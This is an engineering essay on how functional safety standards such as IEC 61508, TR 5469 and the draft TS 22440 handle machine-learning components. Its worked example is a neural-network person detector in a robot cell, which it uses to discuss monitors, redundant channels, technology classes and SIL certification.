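Supervision works well for a speed limit. Suppose a network chooses how fast the robot moves, and the risk analysis allows 250 millimetres per second near people. A monitor compares the measured speed with the limit and cuts the power if the robot exceeds it. An engineer can specify and test this check without knowing anything about the network. Enforcing a position limit is a little harder because the robot can't stop instantly. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels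 another 25 centimetres, so the monitor has to trigger braking when the arm is still that far from the boundary. TR 5469 points to control theory for calculating such margins.

To check the network's answer that nobody is there, the monitor has to detect whether somebody is there, which is the network's own task. A conventional device that could detect people at SIL 2 would make the network unnecessary.

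The monitor could have the easier task of detecting whether anything at all is in the zone. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera by the German sensor maker Sick that monitors a three-dimensional protective field. The camera measures distance by timing reflected light and is certified to performance level c in machinery safety, roughly equivalent to SIL 1. But a monitor that responds to any object would also stop the robot for pallets. TR 5469 warns more generally that if the limits are too simple, the whole system behaves like the limiter and the network adds nothing. The designers could let the network cancel the stop when it recognises a pallet. But the network could then endanger a person by mistaking them for a pallet, so the safety claim would depend on the network again.

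Monitors can also check whether the network is likely to be right. One type compares each image with the training data and stops the robot if the image looks too unfamiliar. This helps when there are new lamps or winter coats, but not when the network misses a person in an ordinary-looking image. Checking the network's confidence has a similar weakness, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, according to TR 5469. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS is working on a monitor that looks for individual body parts as well as whole people, and can find someone who is largely hidden. This monitor also has to recognise people, so it needs much the same evidence as the detector.

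### Blind spots that two channels share

The second channel doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the designers add a heat sensor with a conventional program that reports a person when a large enough area is near skin temperature. The robot stops if either channel detects someone. The network misses 1 person in 1,000 and the heat sensor misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, the two channels together miss 1 person in 100,000.

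Now suppose that 5% of the network's misses happen in conditions that also blind the heat sensor, such as a worker behind a stack of pallets. The probability that both miss becomes

0.001 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0000595,

or about 6 in 100,000. The shared conditions account for five of those six. If the heat sensor otherwise missed only 1 person in 10,000, the total would still be about 5 in 100,000. The designers would gain more from moving the sensor to where it can see behind the pallets.

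Even if the network and the heat sensor fail independently, their combined failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times too high for SIL 2 at one entry an hour. But testing them separately takes far fewer people, about 3,000 for the network and 300 for the heat sensor, compared with 300,000 to test the combined rate directly. This reduction depends entirely on assuming independence, so the assessor should examine that assumption most closely.

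Several networks can also serve as channels. Morikawa and Matsubara consider using three or more, borrowing an idea from ISO 26262 that a hazard requires no further measures if it takes three independent hardware faults to cause it. They acknowledge that it may not be possible to make a network's misses as rare as hardware faults, and that each network may still need measures for the full original SIL. Networks trained on similar photographs also tend to fail on the same difficult photographs.

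TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors for redundant networks. Different sensors probably help most, because two networks given the same dark image both lack the information they need. Part 7 warns that even diverse software can share faults through a common specification. If both teams' instructions say to label only standing people, both networks may miss someone lying down. TR 5469 suggests using verification and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures, but a simulation covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

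Morikawa and Matsubara roughly scored five designs for cost and difficulty, with lower scores better:

| Design | Main difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Extra hardware | 7 |
| Three or more networks | Diverse design and extra hardware | 11 |
| Assessed development process | Tools for explaining networks are immature | 7 |
| Measured failure rate | Little experience with the method | 5 |
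| Record of past use | No retraining | 5 |

They favour the process and measurement designs. The good score for measurement covers the work of recording and evaluating outputs, but it doesn't seem to include the number of trials, which would make measurement one of the most expensive designs at SIL 3. For a function that a simple device can check, the monitor is the better choice despite its hardware cost.

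### Products and research projects

At least one company sells a certified product much like the detector in the robot cell. NeuraSafe, made by the Czech company Invanta, is a camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a danger zone. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the standard. The company calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. The website Brno Region describes it as a camera with a computing unit that runs a neural network.

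Invanta's announcement doesn't name the certifier or say which part of the sensor the claim relied on. An assessor may have accepted test statistics for the network, or the claim may have relied mostly on a conventional check. The certificate therefore shows that a SIL 1 product can contain a learned model, but not how to justify one. Invanta says it is working on higher levels, but there seems to be no publicly documented certificate at SIL 2 or above for a safety function that depends on a learned model.

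Other certificates for AI products can look similar but cover something else. The camera maker LUIS announced in March 2025 that BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry, had certified its AI camera under two sets of test principles for construction machines. LUIS doesn't state a SIL for the camera. TÜV Rheinland audits how car companies manage the development of AI systems, but this doesn't give a product a SIL.

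Research projects have published more about their arguments. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ended in September 2025, developed safety designs for cars, trains and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a project partner, planned designs of increasing complexity to suit the learned model's role. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's monitors check whether an input differs from the training data, whether the model can be trusted on it, and whether it contains enough information for an answer.

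In the railway case, networks are used to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that conventional safety software and the networks implement the safety function together, so the safety claim depends partly on the networks. CORDIS reports that unnamed "relevant entities" assessed the development lifecycle positively, but it mentions no SIL certificate. The project's space partner, AIKO, lists guidelines, software tools and the three case studies among the results.

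The German project safe.trAIn wrote an example safety case for a driverless regional train that uses a neural network to detect obstacles, and had the safety case assessed. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 concerns that such a case must address. Established methods could deal with many of them, including wrong labels and poor robustness. The project could not show that it had dealt with four others: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in unusual situations, uncertainty, and data drift. All four affect how far test results apply to real operation, so they would also weaken a statistical claim. Zeller and Schnitzer report no SIL for the network.

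The French company CLEARSY took the opposite approach in a study for the International Union of Railways, presented in July 2025. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* explains that safety then depends only on a separate controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works inside. This avoids most of the problems with Part 3, provided that the controller can check the network's answer by simpler means.

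Locherer and colleagues, some of whom work for the sensor maker ifm electronic, write about notified bodies, the independent assessors authorised under EU product law. They say these assessors accept the methods for conventional software but still have no concrete, systematic method for AI that they accept in the same way. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning. They note that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which could mean learning in service or any software produced by training. On the broader reading, the robot cell's frozen detector would need this assessment.

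## How the third edition and its companion documents bring machine learning in

TR 5469 classifies AI elements by how well existing methods can assure them and by what they do in the system. This provides a way to deal with learned models that doesn't depend on the disputed row in Table A.2. The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts part of this scheme. A separate specification, TS 22440, is to add requirements for models that the standard's own methods don't fully cover.

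### Classes and usage levels

The technology class describes how far existing methods go:

- Class I: developers can build and review the element under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

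Developers classify each element separately. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the C++ libraries that do a network's arithmetic belong to class I. Existing methods can also handle the software that translates the network into machine code. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III.

A model can learn from data and still belong to class I if engineers can analyse its fitted parameters and check them against what they know. Suppose a program predicts the robot arm's stopping distance d from its speed v as

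d = av + bv²,

with a and b fitted to brake tests. An engineer can recognise a as the reaction time and b as 1 divided by twice the deceleration. If the brakes slow the arm at 2 metres per second squared, b should be close to 0.25, and a fitted value of 0.1 would reveal a mistake. Nobody can check the person detector's millions of parameters this way.

Whether the detector belongs to class II or III depends on the SIL, because the definition of class II refers to the "necessary risk reduction". At SIL 1 it is a plausible class II element, since a few months of staged tests could support the claim that it meets the permitted failure rate. At SIL 2 the developers would need years of tests, or an independent second channel that reduces what the network has to achieve. Without either, the detector is in effect class III. The class therefore depends partly on the results of the safety work, so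 a developer who writes "class II" in the first safety plan is predicting that the methods will be good enough.

The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, automated decisions possible | The person detector |
| A2 | In the safety system, no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
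| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the stop controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A tool that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that plans the robot's path and so affects how often people trigger the stop |
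| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of separation and control | A network on a separate computer that counts finished parts |

TR 5469 then combines the two gradings:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing risk reduction concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

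The table's entries are the same for levels A1 to C, so within that range they depend only on the class. According to a footnote, developers should work out a suitable set of class II requirements for each level, using the report's later chapters. The detector at A1 should clearly need more evidence than a lens diagnostic at A2, but the table doesn't show how much more.

Another footnote allows learning in service only at level D. The frozen detector meets this condition, but a path planner that kept learning in the cell would not, even though it is outside the safety function. In its chapter on automation, TR 5469 only recommends considering such systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

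The class III entry seems too strict at level C. Suppose the robot plans its path with a network that nobody can assure, and a certified light curtain protects people. Poor planning may lead people to trigger the curtain more often, which makes the network level C, and the table then offers no adequate methods. But designers can already handle this under IEC 61508 by assuming the highest demand rate and speed that the robot can physically reach, and choosing the curtain and its distance for those values. The network then can't raise the risk above the calculated level, whatever its class.

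### Deriving acceptance criteria

For models that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 proposes a method with three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from people (which includes training), and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage the developers choose desirable properties, divide them into topics, select methods for each topic and decide what results they will accept. For the detector, this might look as follows, with invented figures:

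| Stage | Property and topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images represent the people who enter, including their postures | Count images by posture | At least 2,000 images of crouching workers, showing at least 100 different people |
| Training | The answer is robust to small changes in the image | Shift each test image by a few pixels | The answer stays the same for 99.9% of images |
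| Operation | The system responds safely to unfamiliar lighting | Compare each image with the training data | The robot stops within 200 milliseconds |

The developers must then argue that these criteria fit a general principle for accepting risk, such as ALARP or GAMAB. ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. GAMAB, which comes from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, so the factory would compare the camera with the light curtain. The report suggests presenting the case for the criteria as an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

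The method gives little help with this final step, which is the hardest. A detector could meet all three criteria in the table and still miss one person in a thousand, because no formula turns the criteria into a rate of dangerous failures. Developers still need statistical tests or a conventional monitor for that. The method's main contribution is requiring developers to set safety criteria for the training data, which largely determines what the network does.

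### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469's architecture doesn't fit adaptive controllers. One of his examples is NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft. An adaptive neural network changed the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and engines so that the pilot could fly normally after some of the surfaces failed.

The wording Ladkin quotes describes a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that ordinary software consults. In the aircraft, the learned part is the controller, which issues commands instead of answering queries.

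Clause 8.1.2 of the published report uses these words differently. There, the parameters hold the knowledge, and the model computes an output from the parameters and the inputs. Ladkin refers to "the draft TR" at one point, so he probably took his quotations from a draft. Most of the mismatch disappears under the published wording, because the aircraft's network also computes a command from its parameters and the sensor readings. Both versions mention a prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges, though he calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable.

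He also objects to a passage stating that the algorithm plays no functional safety role. The published clause fixes this by stating that safety depends on both the model and its parameters. His complaint about undefined terms is still partly right. TR 5469 now defines an AI model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data, but it doesn't define an algorithm. The definition also fits clause 8.1.2 poorly, because a network without its parameters doesn't yet represent anything in particular.

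The point about feedback still holds. Each command to the aircraft changes its movement and therefore the next sensor readings, so small errors can build up in a way that recorded test data won't reveal. According to a note in the published report, its three-stage diagram leaves out such loops. The ban on learning in service also excludes a controller that adapts in flight. Ladkin is therefore right that TR 5469 doesn't deal adequately with adaptive controllers, even though much of his argument concerns wording that later changed. The objection hardly applies to the person detector, because its output for one image has little influence on who appears in the next.

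### The draft third edition

The draft third edition uses the term "software technology class", with a note that the classes relate to what people generally call artificial intelligence. In 2025 BSI, the British standards body, put the draft scope of Part 1 out for comment. Under that draft, IEC 61508 applies to class I software and, together with the additional requirements in TS 22440, to class II software.

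The draft includes no class III software. A note allows the SIL concept to be applied only to the hardware that runs it. A manufacturer could therefore obtain a SIL for the processor that runs a class III detector without obtaining one for detecting people. Customers could easily misunderstand the resulting certificate.

The draft scope of Part 3, also from BSI, is garbled. It begins "Does apply to software algorithmssoftware technology class I" and then names classes II and III without another verb. Read literally, it covers all three classes and doesn't make class II depend on TS 22440, although a note refers to that series for details. If the drafters accidentally left out "does not apply to", it covers only class I. Either reading conflicts with Part 1. Part 1 is the better guide to what the drafters intended, because it gives a complete rule and developers must use Part 3 together with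 it.

The drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions. Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, and Part 3 refers to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the 2025 draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of checking a software tool's output, so the Part 1 reference was at least partly wrong. Such errors are common in drafts, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact wording.

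### What the final drafts change

Voting on the final drafts of Parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, the standards catalogue Genorma still listed Part 1 as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. The 2010 edition is therefore still current.

The summary of changes to Part 1 confirms that the scope contains a "clarification" on artificial intelligence and mentions software technology classes. It doesn't repeat the 2025 rule for each class, so the committee may have changed those rules. The summary also refers to "external guidance", which could mean that TS 22440 has become a recommendation, but this is weak evidence because the same sentence also covers human factors and security.

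Genorma's summary for Part 3 doesn't mention artificial intelligence or the Table A.2 row. The row may be unchanged, or the committee may have considered its removal too minor to list. The 2025 draft of Part 3 still had mandatory technique tables in Annex A, so the edition as a whole hasn't moved away from graded techniques. If the row remains, developers will have to read it alongside a scope that includes some AI software, which would make a general ban even harder to defend.

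The Part 3 summary announces a separate annex with guidance on "data driven systems". Despite its name, the annex isn't relevant to machine learning. In the 2025 draft, the corresponding annex dealt with systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a general-purpose controller that reads its alarm limits from a table. The engineers choose those limits and can check each one.

Other changes do affect the detector, although the committee didn't write them specifically for AI:

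- New requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, suit a retrained network that may get worse on cases it used to handle.
- A new annex covers offline support tools, a category that should include the training program.
- The final draft distinguishes more clearly between the SIL of a whole safety function and the systematic capability of one element, meaning the confidence, on a matching scale, that its developers have sufficiently avoided systematic failures. The detector would need a systematic capability, while the complete stop function would need a SIL.
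- In Part 7, Genorma lists new explanations and examples for claims based on past use, which matter to anyone who wants to use the detector's service record.

### If the standard appears before TS 22440

BSI describes TS 22440 as the work of a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety. The group had planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 the standards organisations deleted that project and registered three parts in its place, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

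Part 3, which contains the examples, was a committee draft in 2026, with a comment period ending on 11 April according to the Serbian standards institute. The public records for Parts 1 and 2 show only their 2024 registration, but the records are old and both parts have probably advanced. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety systems, still listed 22440 as a draft in June. The slides also mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could help with training programs. There is no public sign that any part has been published since.

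The third edition may therefore come out first. Class I software would be unaffected. But if the final scope keeps the 2025 wording, developers of a class II detector couldn't show they had met all the requirements, because some of them wouldn't exist yet. DIN, the German standards body, says developers should use Part 1 of TS 22440 together with the applicable functional safety standards, so class II developers would need both the third edition and TS 22440.

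The developers could agree with the assessor on interim requirements based on TR 5469 and the drafts, and accept that they may have to redo some work later. They could ask for a certificate under the 2010 edition if the assessor still offers one. Or they could base the whole safety claim on a conventional device, which doesn't need TS 22440 if the network has no effect on the safety function.

This gap would leave developers no worse off than now, since the 2010 edition has no procedure for class II. TR 5469 is only informative, meaning it contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations may treat such documents as evidence of good practice. A manufacturer that ignored it would therefore be taking a legal risk.

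### Other ways to regulate learned models

The European railway software standard EN 50716 stays closest to the approach of IEC 61508. It names machine learning in a table of techniques, and its committee is preparing an amendment. Developers have to address machine learning as a technique in its own right, whereas the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades only AI for fault correction. The EN 50716 table therefore clearly covers a person detector on a train. But a single grade for all machine learning does not distinguish a two-parameter brake formula from a deep network, which TR 5469's classes can do.

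ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles*, adds requirements for the whole life of an AI system in a road vehicle. Developers must consider the quality and completeness of their data and assemble evidence for an assurance argument about the overall system. IEC 61508 has no comparable requirements for training data. ISO is now developing a series of full standards under the same number and registered the first part, *Road Vehicles*, on 7 October 2026. The series addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by AI errors, so it fits cases where a network misses a pedestrian even though its hardware and code work as designed.

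UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which consists of explicit safety claims, an argument for each, and evidence. Under IEC 61508, developers mainly have to show that they have met its requirements and used suitable techniques. They don't have to give a single argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the product is safe. To make such an argument for the detector, they would have to explain why the test images resemble the people who will enter this particular factory. UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to track measurements in service that could prove the argument wrong. A manufacturer that tracked how many people crouch, for example, would notice when a new low conveyor made crouching more common and the test results out of date.

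The IET guidance brings a similar approach to functional safety in general through its alternative safety arguments. This approach allows methods that no committee has graded yet, but it gives assessors less to check against. For example, two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same test images are representative enough. TS 22440 could reduce such disagreements if its requirements include measurable criteria, but it would add little to TR 5469 if it leaves developers to choose the criteria.
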